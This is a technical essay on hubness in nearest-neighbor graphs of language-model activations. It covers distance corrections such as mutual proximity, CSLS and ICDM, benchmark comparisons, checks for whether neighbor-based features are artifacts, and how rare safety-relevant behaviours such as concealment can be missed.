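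The corrected distance between *x* and *y* is 1 − MP, which, ties aside, is the share of other points that are closer to *x* or to *y* than the two are to each other. Suppose a hub is the 3rd nearest neighbor of *x*, but *x* is only the 400th nearest neighbor of the hub. At least 399 points then count toward this share. If an ordinary point is the 8th nearest neighbor of *x*, and *x* is its 12th, at most 18 points do. After the correction, the ordinary point is much closer to *x* than the hub is, even though the hub was closer before.

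Inverted softmax comes from searches in which the queries and the targets are different kinds of objects, such as captions and images. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of query *i* to target *j*, it computes

$$\hat S_{ij}=\frac{\exp(S_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{i'}\exp(S_{i'j}/\tau)}$$

An ordinary softmax would make the scores of all targets for one query add up to 1. Here the scores of all queries for one target add up to 1, so a target that is similar to every query has to divide the same total among them. For ranking, this amounts to subtracting a penalty from the similarity:

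$$S_{ij}-\tau\ln\sum_{i'}\exp(S_{i'j}/\tau)$$

The temperature τ controls how much each query affects the penalty. At a very low τ, the penalty is close to the target's highest similarity to any query. At a very high τ, it approaches the target's average similarity to all queries plus a constant, so it changes the ranking in the same way as centering the query vectors.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* that inverted softmax equalizes the total retrieval probability of the targets but leaves the queries unconstrained. Their extension uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of the score table until all queries have equal totals and all targets do too. A query's own factor does not affect the order of its results, but including the queries changes the estimated penalties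 of the targets.

An investigator could apply either method to activations by using the same set as both queries and targets. They would need to exclude each activation's similarity to itself from the sums, because at a low τ it would outweigh everything else.

### How far does hubness fall?

Salvy and colleagues compared seven corrections on 17 combinations of data and encoder. Sixteen combined one of four image collections with one of four image encoders, and the last was a music archive with an audio encoder. None contained text. Their main measure of hubness was

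$$h=\frac{\text{average } N_5 \text{ of the most popular 1\% of points}}{5}$$

A value of 8.8 means these points appear 8.8 times as often as an average point, so they fill 8.8% of all places. Without hubness, the value would be slightly above 2.

| Correction | Hub measure *h* | Antihub share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20% |
| Scaling vectors to length one | 6.0 | 12% |
| Mutual proximity (normal approximation) | 4.5 | 8% |
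| Local scaling | 4.1 | 5% |
| DisSimLocal | 3.3 | 1% |
| CSLS | 3.2 | 4% |
| NICDM | 3.1 | 3% |
| ICDM | 1.7 | 0% |

ICDM gave the lowest *h* in all 17 cases. The three methods that remove about half of the advantage in one round, local scaling, CSLS and NICDM, all gave a much higher *h*. The comparison somewhat favors the methods with a neighborhood size, because Salvy and colleagues tried four sizes and kept whichever gave the lowest *h*.

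Hubs in language models can be stronger than this. In Nielsen and colleagues' last-layer results for Pythia on Pile10k, hubs were 0.8% of the contexts and filled 15% of the places in the nearest-neighbor lists. That would correspond to an *h* of roughly 15 or more, although these results used *k* = 10.

Schnitzer and colleagues found that mutual proximity reduced hubness more than NICDM did, the opposite of Salvy and colleagues' result. Across 30 datasets, mostly of biological measurements, texts, images and music, the average skewness of *N*₅ fell from 2.5 to 0.94 with NICDM and to 0.29 with mutual proximity. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Schnitzer and colleagues calculated mutual proximity by counting points exactly, whereas Salvy and colleagues fitted a normal curve to each point's distances. Because most points are far away, they largely determine the curve, which may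 fit poorly for the few nearest points that make up a neighbor list. The two studies also used different data and measures of hubness.

The two papers also disagree about whether iteration helps. Schnitzer and colleagues left out ICDM because further rounds brought "only very minor improvements" while requiring more computation, and later comparisons also omitted it. The drop from 3.1 to 1.7 suggests that further rounds meaningfully reduce hubness. It is less clear whether they also improve the neighbors, since Salvy and colleagues did not compare the corrections on a task with known labels.

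They did show that an extension of ICDM helped in their own application, scoring generated images. A standard way to do this is to check how close the images are to real ones. With the correction and one image encoder, the correlation between this score and how often people mistook generated photographs for real ones rose from 0.82 to 0.95 on one collection and from 0.67 to 0.82 on another. One generated image was a neighbor of 64 real images before the correction and of 4 after it. Those 4 resembled it more than the original 64 did on average.

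### Lower hubness without better neighbors

Researchers usually test whether a correction improves neighbor lists by predicting each point's known label from the labels of its nearest neighbors. Schnitzer and colleagues did this with five neighbors. Accuracy changed little on the 17 datasets with a skewness below 1.4 and mostly rose on the 13 with higher skewness. The largest gain was on Twitter posts about musicians, where accuracy rose from 26.6% to 53.0% with NICDM and to 50.8% with mutual proximity. No dataset had a statistically significant loss.

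The size of the gain did not follow the fall in skewness, however. On movie reviews, mutual proximity cut skewness from 4.07 to 0.36, but accuracy rose only from 75.7% to 76.7%. On a dataset of chemical compounds called Dorothea, NICDM left skewness almost unchanged, at 11.72 instead of 12.91, yet accuracy rose from 90.2% to 93.0%. (Nine in ten of these compounds have the same label, so 90% is about what constant guessing would achieve.)

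Both corrections made hubs better neighbors. On the nine datasets with a skewness above 2, an average of 46% of hubs' appearances were in the neighbor lists of points with a different label. Either correction reduced this share to about 35%. But some places in the lists went to former antihubs, whose labels differed about as often. For all other points, the share was 28%.

The largest comparison, Feldbauer and Flexer's *A comprehensive empirical comparison of hubness reduction in high-dimensional spaces* (2018), tested 12 methods on 50 datasets. For each method, they chose the settings that gave the lowest skewness on one part of the data, then measured skewness and accuracy on another part.

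| Method | Effect on hubness | Effect on accuracy | Share of neighbor links that are mutual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 50% |
| Local scaling | Strong reduction | Better than Euclidean and cosine distance | 74% |
| NICDM | Strong reduction | Better than Euclidean distance | 75% |
| Mutual proximity | Strong reduction | Better than Euclidean distance | 73% |
| DisSimLocal | Strongest reduction | Mixed, with clear losses on several datasets | 76% |
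| Shared neighbors | Strong reduction | Worse than cosine distance | 43% |
| Localized centering | Slight increase on average | About the same | 76% |

A method's effect on hubness does not always match its effect on accuracy. The clearest examples are shared-neighbor similarity, which lowered skewness but made the neighbors worse, and localized centering, which raised skewness without making them worse. When Feldbauer and Flexer ranked all the methods on each criterion, the ranks for mutual links had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranks for accuracy. The ranks for reducing the association between popularity and closeness to a local center had practically none (−0.05). An investigator who corrects distances should therefore report the share of mutual links as well as skewness. A high share also means that a mutual graph would discard fewer links.

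The closest evidence to language-model activations comes from the text embeddings of Nielsen and Hansen. They tested mutual proximity and a method they call f-norm, which replaces the values of each coordinate with random draws from a standard normal distribution, keeps their order, and then scales every vector to length one. These are the results for one of their four publicly available models on the newsgroup posts:

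| Correction | Skewness of *N*₁₀ | Robin Hood score | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.58 | 0.37 | 31.8% |
| f-norm | 2.15 | 0.34 | 31.6% |
| Mutual proximity | 13.06 | 0.28 | 29.2% |
| f-norm, then mutual proximity | 1.89 | 0.30 | 28.9% |

F-norm removed most of the skewness and hardly changed the error. Mutual proximity nearly doubled the skewness and lowered the error. The other three models had the same pattern. Skewness rose because of the blank posts. Ten of them still had counts above 100 after mutual proximity, while the counts of most other posts became more equal. Skewness divides by the cube of the standard deviation, so the same few extreme points raise it more when the other counts vary less. The Robin Hood score, which is less sensitive to extreme points, fell as expected. When both corrections were applied together, every blank post had a count between 4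 and 17.

On the news articles and the Yahoo questions, where these models had a skewness of only about 2, the corrections made almost no difference to the error. Nielsen and Hansen also trained 540 models of their own and found that the combined method lowered the error whenever the original skewness was above 3. They suggest a threshold of 3 as a rule of thumb. Some of the benefit may be unrelated to hubs, because f-norm also removes rogue dimensions.

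Better neighbors do not guarantee better-separated clusters either. Schnitzer and colleagues measured separation with the Goodman-Kruskal index,

$$I=\frac{Q_c-Q_d}{Q_c+Q_d}$$

which compares pairs of points that share a label with pairs that do not. *Q*<sub>c</sub> counts the comparisons in which the pair with a shared label is closer, and *Q*<sub>d</sub> counts those in which it is farther apart. Mutual proximity raised this index or left it unchanged on 27 of the 30 datasets, but NICDM did so on only 17. On a dataset of radar signals, NICDM raised accuracy from 85.5% to 94.3% while the index fell from 0.31 to 0.07. NICDM divides by local distances, which can improve the order within each neighbor list but make distances in different regions harder to compare.

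Whether accuracy or separation matters more depends on the clustering algorithm. Leiden on an unweighted kNN graph uses only the neighbor lists, so accuracy is the better guide. Separation matters more for methods that use the distances themselves, such as agglomerative clustering. Ordinary k-means can't use most of these corrections, because it needs vectors to average and they produce only distances. For Leiden, the main direct evidence is still the single-cell study by Amblard and colleagues, where corrections helped mostly in datasets with a high intrinsic dimension.

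### Real prototypes and rare groups

None of the formulas uses information about meaning, so a correction also penalizes points that are legitimately close to many others. In the CSLS example, suppose the candidate with *r* = 0.8 is a typical case of concealment, surrounded by other clear cases, and the query is a less clear case. Suppose also that the candidate with *r* = 0.5 is an isolated activation about something else. CSLS would still rank the isolated candidate higher, because the numbers in the example haven't changed.

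Nielsen and colleagues point out that researchers have developed many ways to reduce hubness but have paid little attention to whether it is always harmful. Their own prediction hubs are an example of useful hubs. Applying the Sinkhorn method to a model's next-token predictions would remove these hubs but ruin the predictions, because it would give a comma the same total probability as the rarest token in the vocabulary. Hubs that serve well as cluster prototypes could also become less useful if corrected.

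Corrections have a limited effect on rare groups. With *k* = 15, each of the 12 unusual activations from the first section has at least four neighbors from outside the group, because the group has only 11 other members. A correction can only change which outside activations are included.

That could still help. In the earlier example with 10,000 activations, the 12 merged with a group of 500 if at least 16 of their 48 outside links led to it. Without hubs, those links might spread over all 20 groups of that size, with two or three links to each, and the 12 would stay separate. In a dataset of 100,000 activations, two links to the same group were enough for a merger, and some group would almost certainly receive two even if the 48 links spread at random over 200 groups. A correction therefore can't keep the 12 separate if the behavior is too rare in the dataset. It also won't redirect their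 outside links if they share a topic with one large group, since that similarity is real.

### Neighborhood size, sample and new points

Most of the corrections need a neighborhood size, which can differ from the *k* of the graph. The choice of size often makes little difference. *MINER* (Alquwayfili, AlMeshal and colleagues, 2026) uses CSLS to find images that match a caption, and its results were about the same with 5, 10 or 20 neighbors. With one neighbor, the share of captions for which the right image ranked first was about one percentage point lower.

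In *Are we describing the same sound?*, Peter, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) embedded 150 words that listeners had used to describe piano performances, and compared each word's neighbors with groups made by professional musicians. An approximate form of mutual proximity, with a neighborhood size of eight, raised agreement by roughly 20% for lists of about eight neighbors but lowered it for shorter lists. A correction can thus improve a neighborhood as a whole while making its closest members less accurate, which matters to an investigator who reads only the top few texts.

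Choosing the neighborhood size that gives the lowest skewness is convenient because it requires no labels. But the low skewness is then partly a result of that choice, so it is not independent evidence that the correction worked.

NICDM divides by zero when an activation has at least as many exact duplicates as the neighborhood size, because its average neighbor distance is then zero. Activations of identical first tokens would cause this, so an investigator should remove duplicates before correcting distances as well as before counting neighbors.

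Every correction also depends on the sample, because a point's surroundings are the other points in the dataset. Adding 10,000 activations from computer code would change the corrections for the code activations already there, and perhaps for others. A related problem arises in search engines, which have to estimate each target's penalty from stored earlier queries because future queries are unknown. Pan and colleagues found that when the stored queries were very different from the targets, both inverted softmax and the Sinkhorn method did worse, with Sinkhorn suffering more. Penalties estimated on ordinary chat may therefore be wrong for the unusual texts that a safety search is meant to find.

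New points are easy to handle if the only aim is to find their neighbors. After ICDM, each old point *x*ᵢ has a fixed factor δᵢ, the product of its corrections over all rounds. The neighbors of a new point *q* are the old points with the smallest *d*(*q*, *x*ᵢ)δᵢ. This leaves out the new point's own factor, which would multiply every candidate's distance equally and so wouldn't change their order. NICDM and CSLS can also rank neighbors without the new point's own correction.

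Actual corrected distances for new points are harder to compute. Salvy and colleagues choose the new point's factor so that its average corrected distance to its neighbors matches that of the old points. This assumes the new point comes from the same distribution as the old ones. A point far from all the data would get a very small factor, which would make it look close. They therefore reject any new point whose factor differs too much from those of its neighbors, and check this at two neighborhood sizes. Schnitzer and colleagues note that exact mutual proximity requires recomputing all the distances and proximities for a new point.

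### Computing costs and software

Exact corrections start from the distances between all pairs of points. A million activations have a trillion such distances, which would take about 4 terabytes to store at four bytes each. Feldbauer and Flexer timed the methods on a single processor core with 10,000 points of 10,000 dimensions.

| Step | Time | Growth with the number of points *n* |
|---|---|---|
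| All Euclidean distances | 26 seconds | *n*² |
| NICDM, given the distances | 3 seconds | *n*² |
| Local scaling, given the distances | 4 seconds | *n*² |
| Mutual proximity with normal curves, given the distances | 8 seconds | *n*² |
| DisSimLocal, including the distances | 51 seconds | *n*² |
| Exact mutual proximity, given the distances | 23 minutes | *n*³ |

Most corrections add little to the time needed to compute the distances. The exception is exact mutual proximity, which for a million points would take a million times as long as computing the distances, or more than 40 years on a single core.

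Sampling greatly reduces the computation that mutual proximity requires. Schnitzer and colleagues estimated each point's normal curve from its distances to only 30 random points, so the computation needed to fit the curves grows in proportion to *n*. Classification accuracy was about the same as with the exact method, but hubness fell less. They used this version in a music service with 11,229 songs, which recommended five similar songs for each one. The most frequently recommended song had appeared in 242 lists. After the change, no song appeared in more than 70. The share of songs that listeners could reach through recommendations rose from 73% to 86%.

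Corrections that use only nearby points can be applied without computing all pairwise distances. An investigator can run a fast approximate search for, say, each activation's 100 nearest neighbors, correct those distances, and keep the 15 nearest. But if hubs have already displaced a true neighbor from the first 100, reordering those 100 cannot recover it.

*Fast approximate hubness reduction for large high-dimensional data* (Feldbauer, Leodolter and colleagues) presents approximate methods whose time and memory grow in proportion to the number of points. The scikit-hubness package by Feldbauer, Rattei and Flexer contains exact and approximate versions of mutual proximity, local scaling and DisSimLocal, and also computes skewness and the Robin Hood score. It extends scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and users can turn on a correction with one extra setting. The package dates from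 2019, before researchers considered ICDM for reducing hubs, but Salvy and colleagues have released code for ICDM.

With these tools, a first test on middle-layer activations would be fairly easy. An investigator could build one graph from raw distances and another from corrected ones, run the same clustering on both, and compare how well each recovers known properties. Gordon and colleagues came close to this when they weighted the links between susceptibility vectors with the local-scaling formula, but they chose the neighbors by uncorrected distance, so every *k*-occurrence stayed the same. A correction of a few percent has little effect when it only changes link weights, but it can change much of a neighbor list when the candidates' distances differ by only a few percent.

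## How can one tell whether a feature found through neighbors is an artifact?

Comparing the clusters from a raw graph and a corrected one shows how much hubs affect the groups overall, but an investigator usually wants to know whether a particular feature is an artifact. The seven checks below start with the one that takes the least work. They combine steps from several lines of research, and nobody appears to have published the whole series for language-model activations.

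### 1. Compare the neighbor counts with a baseline

The investigator first computes *N*ₖ for every point, then the skewness of *N*ₖ, the share of points that are antihubs, and the share of neighbor-list places filled by the 1% of points with the highest *N*ₖ. These numbers are hard to interpret without a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the conclusion.

| Baseline | What it preserves | What the comparison can show |
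|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every point | Only *n* and *k* | Whether there are hubs at all |
| Normal data with the same mean and covariance | How the variance is spread over directions | Whether geometry alone could produce hubs this strong |
| Each coordinate shuffled across points | The distribution of each coordinate | Little, because shuffling usually strengthens hubs |
| The same model with random weights | The architecture and the texts | Whether the hubs depend on training |

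The normal baseline, which Hu used for vocabulary vectors, is the most useful. Comparing activations with their shuffled version could miss serious hubs. A random rotation of the activations is no use here because it leaves every distance unchanged and so gives the same neighbor graph. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists it among null models (comparison systems that lack the mechanism in question) that take little compute.

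If the normal data have hubs as strong as those in the activations, the hubs need no further explanation, which counts against any feature whose group depends on them. Hubs stronger than those in the normal data may come from duplicates, clusters or real prototypes, so they are not necessarily worse.

The same baseline can test the group itself. Let *T* be some measure of how distinct the group is, such as the share of its links that stay inside it. The investigator runs the whole pipeline on *B* null datasets and computes

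$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 20 null datasets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. If the investigator picked the most striking of several hundred groups, each *T*<sub>b</sub> must also come from the most striking group in its null dataset. Otherwise the test compares a group chosen for being striking with groups that were not.

Medical researchers use a similar test. *Transdiagnostic inflammatory subgroups among psychiatric disorders and their relevance to role functioning* compares its clusters with 1,000 simulations from a single normal distribution fitted to the data. Activations can pass this test easily, because having texts in two languages could be enough. Failing it is a reason to doubt the group, but passing is little evidence that the group's label is correct.

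### 2. Find out what the hubs are

The investigator next reads the texts behind the top 50 or so hubs and some of the texts whose neighbor lists include those hubs. They then compute the rank correlation of *N*ₖ with distance from the overall mean, distance from the nearest cluster center, vector length, token position and token frequency.

A feature is more likely to be an artifact if its members' nearest-neighbor lists are full of hubs that are first tokens, punctuation or garbled text. The same is true if the number of neighbor lists a point appears in correlates with its distance from the mean about as strongly as in random data, where the correlation was about −0.87. A correlation with distance from a cluster's own center is harder to interpret, because a good prototype is also central.

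Token frequency is also an ambiguous sign of an artifact. Nielsen and colleagues found that the harmless prediction hubs followed token frequency, while the junk hubs among vocabulary vectors did not. Some hubs also had a frequency of zero in their counts for reasons unrelated to the model. Llama often predicts a full stop joined to a line break, but this token never occurs in their Pile10k sample because someone had separated the two when preparing the text. An investigator should count tokens in exactly the text that the model processed.

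### 3. Count the bad appearances

Where points have labels, Radovanović and colleagues also counted the bad list entries, in which the two labels differ, separately for each point:

$$N_k(x)=GN_k(x)+BN_k(x)$$

*BN*ₖ is the number of bad appearances and *GN*ₖ the number of good ones. A hub with few bad appearances is probably a useful prototype, but one with many could be harmful.

The raw share of bad appearances can mislead because it depends on the number of labels. In the 50 datasets of Radovanović and colleagues, 52% of the list entries for newsgroup posts were bad, compared with 40% for movie reviews. But random neighbors would be bad about 95% of the time for the posts, which come from 20 groups, and about 50% of the time for the reviews, which have only two labels. The newsgroup neighbors are therefore far better than chance, and the movie-review neighbors only slightly better. A single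 hub can be judged the same way, by checking whether its bad share is close to what random links would give.

Radovanović and colleagues tested whether bad hubs do harm by letting each point's nearest neighbors vote on its label and giving less weight to neighbors with unusually many bad appearances. The weighting improved accuracy on the six datasets they show. But a classifier that models the borders between classes lost more accuracy when they removed the points with the most bad appearances than when they removed random points. Bad hubs often lie near such borders, so an investigator should examine them before removing them.

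This check can't be used on a previously unknown feature, because nobody has labels for it. Labels for language, topic or source document are easier to get, but many bad appearances under those labels are only grounds for suspicion. If a model represents concealment the same way in emails and in fiction, a good prototype of concealment will have many bad appearances when the labels are topics.

### 4. Remove the hubs and cluster again

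The investigator can delete the top 1% of hubs, rebuild the graph and check whether the group is still there. Amblard and colleagues found that new hubs usually replace the deleted ones, so it helps to also apply one of the corrections from the previous section to the full dataset. Deleting the same number of random points shows how much the clusters change when any points are removed.

To measure whether a group survives reclustering, one can find the new group that overlaps most with it and divide the number of members they share by the number that belong to at least one of them. A score for the whole clustering, such as the adjusted Rand index, is the wrong measure because it barely registers small groups. Twenty groups of 500 activations contain about 2.5 million pairs that share a group, while a group of 12 contains 66, so the 12 could scatter completely and the index would barely change.

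The feature is in doubt if deleting the hubs breaks up its group but the random deletions do not. It could still be real, because the deleted hubs may have been prototypes that linked the members for good reason. The second and third checks help tell these cases apart.

### 5. Repeat with other samples, seeds and values of *k*

A group that appears only with one random seed, or only at *k* = 15, is probably an artifact. Disappearing at a larger *k* is weaker evidence of one, because a small real group may merge with a larger one once its members' neighbor lists must include points outside the group.

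An artifact can be stable across samples, so stability alone doesn't show that a feature is real. Radovanović and colleagues argue that hubness is a property of the data distribution rather than an accident of a finite sample. A new sample will usually contain different individual hubs, but they will lie in the same central regions and may connect the same kind of group. Rumbelow's stability statistic for exemplar regions has the same limitation.

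One remedy is to measure how stable groups are in data without the structure of interest. The psychiatric study compared the stability of its clusters with that of clusters in randomly permuted data. For activations, one could use the normal baseline from the first check. If groups in the baseline reappear as reliably as groups in the real activations, the stability of the real groups is not evidence for the feature.

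*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that several incompatible explanations may fit the same data equally well, and that more precise estimates do not show which is correct. For example, repeated runs can show that the same 40 texts belong together, but not whether they share concealment, a formal tone or both.

### 6. Plant a known signal

An investigator can test a pipeline by adding a small number of texts with a known property to the dataset, running the pipeline without using that knowledge, and checking whether it groups those texts together. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust the features it does find. Varying the number of added texts shows how rare a property can be before the pipeline misses it. The investigator should also add texts chosen at random, since a pipeline that groups those together too is producing artifacts.

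It is cheaper to add a fixed vector *v* to a few activations, but this is a harder test than it sounds. Take the earlier example of 10,000 random normal points in 1,000 dimensions, and add *v* to 12 of them. The 12 do not get any closer together, because *v* cancels when we subtract one from another. They only move away from the other points, by |*v*|² in average squared distance. With *k* = 15, a typical member makes another member's list only if this gap exceeds the advantage of the 15 nearest outsiders, which requires roughly

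$$\lVert v\rVert^2 > 2.97\sqrt{6d+4\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

For *d* = 1,000, |*v*| has to be about 16, which is half the length of a typical point. These data have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, so the 12 points are 16 standard deviations from the rest along *v*. A simple classifier using that direction would separate them perfectly at a much smaller shift, which would hardly change the neighbor lists. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so a smaller shift may be enough, but the example shows why a search that finds nothing is poor evidence that a feature is absent.

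The closest published experiment tested sparse autoencoders. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, the most common directions were active on about 6% of samples and the rarest on about 0.0003%. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common. Nobody seems to have published the same test for neighbor graphs.

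The feature becomes more credible if the pipeline recovers planted groups as small as the feature's own. Otherwise, the investigator has to explain how the pipeline could have found the feature.

### 7. Test new texts and intervene on the model

A group always differs from the rest of the data on the measurements used to form it, so the investigator should test the group's label on new texts, chosen before computing their activations. Some of these texts should fit the label, and others should be similar but not fit it. If the texts that don't fit join the group as often as those that do, that is evidence against the feature.

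Intervening on the direction then tests whether the model uses it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) carefully applies such a test to sparse-autoencoder features in two small Pythia models. It uses 60% of the data to train the autoencoders, 20% to assign each feature the next token it is most strongly associated with, and 20% to test the effect of removing the feature. A feature passes if removing it harms the model's prediction of the associated token significantly more than its prediction of other tokens.

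The association test rejected all 16 null features, such as random directions. Of the 405 strongly associated features, only 45% passed the removal test, compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. A strong association was therefore informative, but far from enough to establish the claimed effect.

The removal test itself may cause some of the failures. In the smaller model, it detected 90% of directions built to affect the token, and 40% of the associated features passed. In the larger model, the built directions often had the wrong effect, so a failure is hard to interpret. When the experimenters instead activated features where they were normally inactive, 65% passed. Networks can also have backup pathways that compensate for a deletion. A failed intervention therefore counts against a feature only if the same test works on a direction with a known effect.

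A successful intervention can also mislead, because it is evidence that the direction affects the output but not necessarily that its label is correct. Suppose that a group labeled "deception" consists mostly of evasive answers in interviews. Adding its average direction might make the model write evasively, which would seem to confirm the label even though the direction represents only an interview style. The investigator can distinguish the two by testing the direction on honest but evasive answers and on direct, confident lies. The investigator should also try a direction from another group of the same size with similar tokens, since any large change to an activation can disturb the output.

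### Readable groups from random models

Many reports of new features rely on examples that clearly share a theme. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how strong this evidence is in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with randomized weights. A language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

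The random models' scores were often close to the trained models' scores, especially at larger sizes. Only a control that gave every occurrence of a token fresh random noise scored near chance. A random network still maps the same token to similar vectors, so a feature for one word is easy to describe even if the model has learned nothing. Neighbor groups from a random network would presumably be easy to describe for the same reason.

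Heap and colleagues found that trained and random models differ in how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, whereas features of random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens. An investigator can compute this spread for a group of features in minutes. Heap and colleagues argue that high average scores don't prove that autoencoders learn something from trained models, but they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing.

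Korznikov and colleagues found a similar problem in trained models. They forced an autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random starting values, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Its features scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder, and worked about as well for editing facts in the model's output. With fixed random directions, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Learned directions therefore matter somewhat, but a successful edit with a feature is still weaker evidence against its being an artifact than it appears.

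A theme can also be narrower than its label. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took features that seemed to represent reasoning and inserted the tokens that most activated them into texts without any reasoning. This alone significantly activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. A group can be tested the same way, by inserting its most typical words into unrelated texts and checking whether the new activations join it.

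Running the whole pipeline on a model with random weights is a stricter control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which standard brain-scan analysis found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. In the paper's test, simple classifiers could detect the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a language model, but no layer gave significantly better results than the same layer in 100 randomized copies. Better-than-chance accuracy was therefore no evidence that training had produced the result, though BERT may still represent sentiment.

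### A hypothetical audit

In this invented example, an investigator has 10,000 activations and uses *k* = 15, so the neighbor lists have 150,000 places. The 100 points that appear most often (1% of the total) fill 45,000 of those places (30%). These hubs have an average *N*₁₅ of 450, compared with 15 for all points and 10.6 for the other 9,900. A typical list contains four or five hubs.

If every point had an equal chance, the top 1% would average about 26 appearances and fill less than 2% of the places in the neighbor lists, so the hubs are real. But in random normal data with very many dimensions, the top 1% would average about 440 appearances and fill 29% of the places, so hubs this strong could arise without any shared meaning. Testing whether they did here requires a comparison with random normal data that has the same covariance as the activations.

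Skewness would be a poor substitute for the share of places that hubs fill, which is 30% here. If all 100 hubs had the same count and all other points had the same lower count, the skewness would be 9.8 whether that share was 30% or 3%.

The investigator is interested in 40 non-hub activations that seem to involve concealment. Their neighbor lists have 600 places in total. The table gives two possible sets of results.

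| Measurement | Probably an artifact | Probably not an artifact of hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Places filled by the 100 hubs | 330 | 120 |
| Places filled by other members of the group | 60 | 400 |
| Members still together after deleting the hubs | 9 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Members still together after deleting 100 random points | 36 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Planted groups of 40 that the pipeline recovers | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
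| New texts with concealment that join the group | 5% | 60% |
| Similar new texts without concealment that join it | 4% | 4% |

In the first case, the members have little in common except the hubs, and the label predicts almost nothing about new texts. In the second, the members are mostly one another's nearest neighbors and the label predicts well, so the investigator can then intervene on the model. The hubs fill 30% of all places in both cases, so the investigator cannot tell from that figure alone whether the feature is an artifact.

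## What does hubness mean for the search for safety-relevant features?

The audit in the previous section can expose a false feature, but a safety search can also miss a real one. Deception, hidden knowledge and harmful intent are rare in ordinary text, and an investigator who finds no group for one of them may wrongly conclude that the model does not represent it. Rarity alone can cause such a miss, and hubs can make it more likely.

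### Eight prompts in 10,000

Suppose that 8 of 10,000 prompts show the behavior and that *k* is 15. Each of the 8 has only 7 others like it, so at least 8 of its 15 neighbors must be prompts without the behavior. Across all 8 neighbor lists, that is at least 64 of the 120 places, even if there are no hubs.

If a behavior occurs in one prompt in 1,250, a sample of 20,000 prompts would contain 16 examples, just enough to fill one another's lists of 15 nearest neighbors. For a behavior that occurs in one prompt in a million, this would take 16 million prompts. Lowering *k*, the number of neighbors in each list, to 7 would let 8 examples fill one another's lists without forced links to unrelated prompts, but a graph with fewer links tends to break larger groups into fragments.

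Hubs influence which prompts fill the 64 outside places. If hubs had the same 15% share as among Pythia's last-layer contexts, they would take about 10 of the 64. At the 30% share in the invented audit, they would take about 19. The other places would go mostly to prompts with a similar topic, format or language. Nielsen and colleagues point out that when distances concentrate, a little noise is likely to change which points are closest. Some of these neighbors may therefore be close to arbitrary.

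The problem is worse if the rare prompts are antihubs, which is plausible if their unusual content puts them far from the center of the data. Complete antihubs don't appear even in one another's neighbor lists. If 4 of the 8 are complete antihubs, the largest possible number of links inside the group falls from 56 to 28. If all 8 are, it falls to zero, and all 120 of the group's links go to prompts outside it. A graph that keeps every link would then group each of the 8 with its neighbors' content, and a mutual graph would leave each one unconnected. Either way, the investigator would not see that the 8 had anything in common.

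The 8 prompts could be far from all the others without producing this result. If they are close together, they will appear in one another's nearest-neighbor lists even if they appear in no ordinary prompt's list, and a mutual nearest-neighbor graph could isolate them cleanly.

Finding nothing is stronger evidence that a group is absent when the pipeline reliably finds groups that do exist. Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that the data contain a group of a certain size. If the pipeline recovers 80% of planted groups of that size, finding nothing lowers the probability to 17%. If it recovers 20%, the probability falls only to 44%. An investigator who has not planted any groups does not know how far to lower the probability.

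### An analogy from text retrieval

Research on search systems suggests how quickly common content can displace rare content. In *The Crowded Embedding Space*, Ashrafi and Roth (2026) mixed 50 plot summaries of film noir, a style of dark crime film, with growing numbers of action, thriller and crime plots, and checked whether each noir plot's nearest neighbor was also noir. With about 2,000 other plots in the mix, the nearest neighbor was noir less than 20% of the time.

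Nearest neighbors still reflected differences in meaning in much larger collections. For 100 pairs of questions with the same meaning, the matching question was still the nearest neighbor more than half of the time among roughly 200,000 others. Ashrafi and Roth suggest that subtle attributes such as tone are especially likely to be lost. If deception is more like a tone than a topic, it might also disappear from neighbor lists early as a collection grows.

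The analogy is limited because Ashrafi and Roth used embeddings of whole texts and images, not language-model activations, and measured crowding by similar content rather than hubs. Even the crowded lists contained a real signal, since a neighbor chosen at random from the 2,000 plots would be noir only about 2% of the time. Ashrafi and Roth also kept the rare group at a fixed size, whereas a larger sample of real traffic would contain more examples of the rare behavior.

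One of their proposed remedies, filtering by known attributes before the search, could also work for activations. Suppose a million prompts include 800 examples of a behavior, and a filter that takes little compute keeps 90% of those and 5% of everything else. About 50,700 prompts remain, including 720 examples. A random sample of the same size would include about 41. But the filter requires some idea of what the behavior looks like, so it is less useful for a behavior nobody has thought of.

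### Harmful prompts

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando searched for features of harmful prompts among SAE features from three layers of Gemma 2 2B. After statistical testing and filtering by a language model, none remained at layer 0, one at layer 8 and three at layer 11. For math and coding prompts, most of the surviving features were at layer 0. The pattern fits the expectation that deeper layers represent more abstract properties, but four features are too few to establish it.

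The surviving features fired significantly more on harmful prompts than on random ones. This is a lenient check, because random prompts also differ from harmful ones in topic and vocabulary, so a feature for weapons in general could pass it. The system also began with labeled groups of prompts, so its success is weak evidence that a neighbor graph could have found the harmful prompts without labels.

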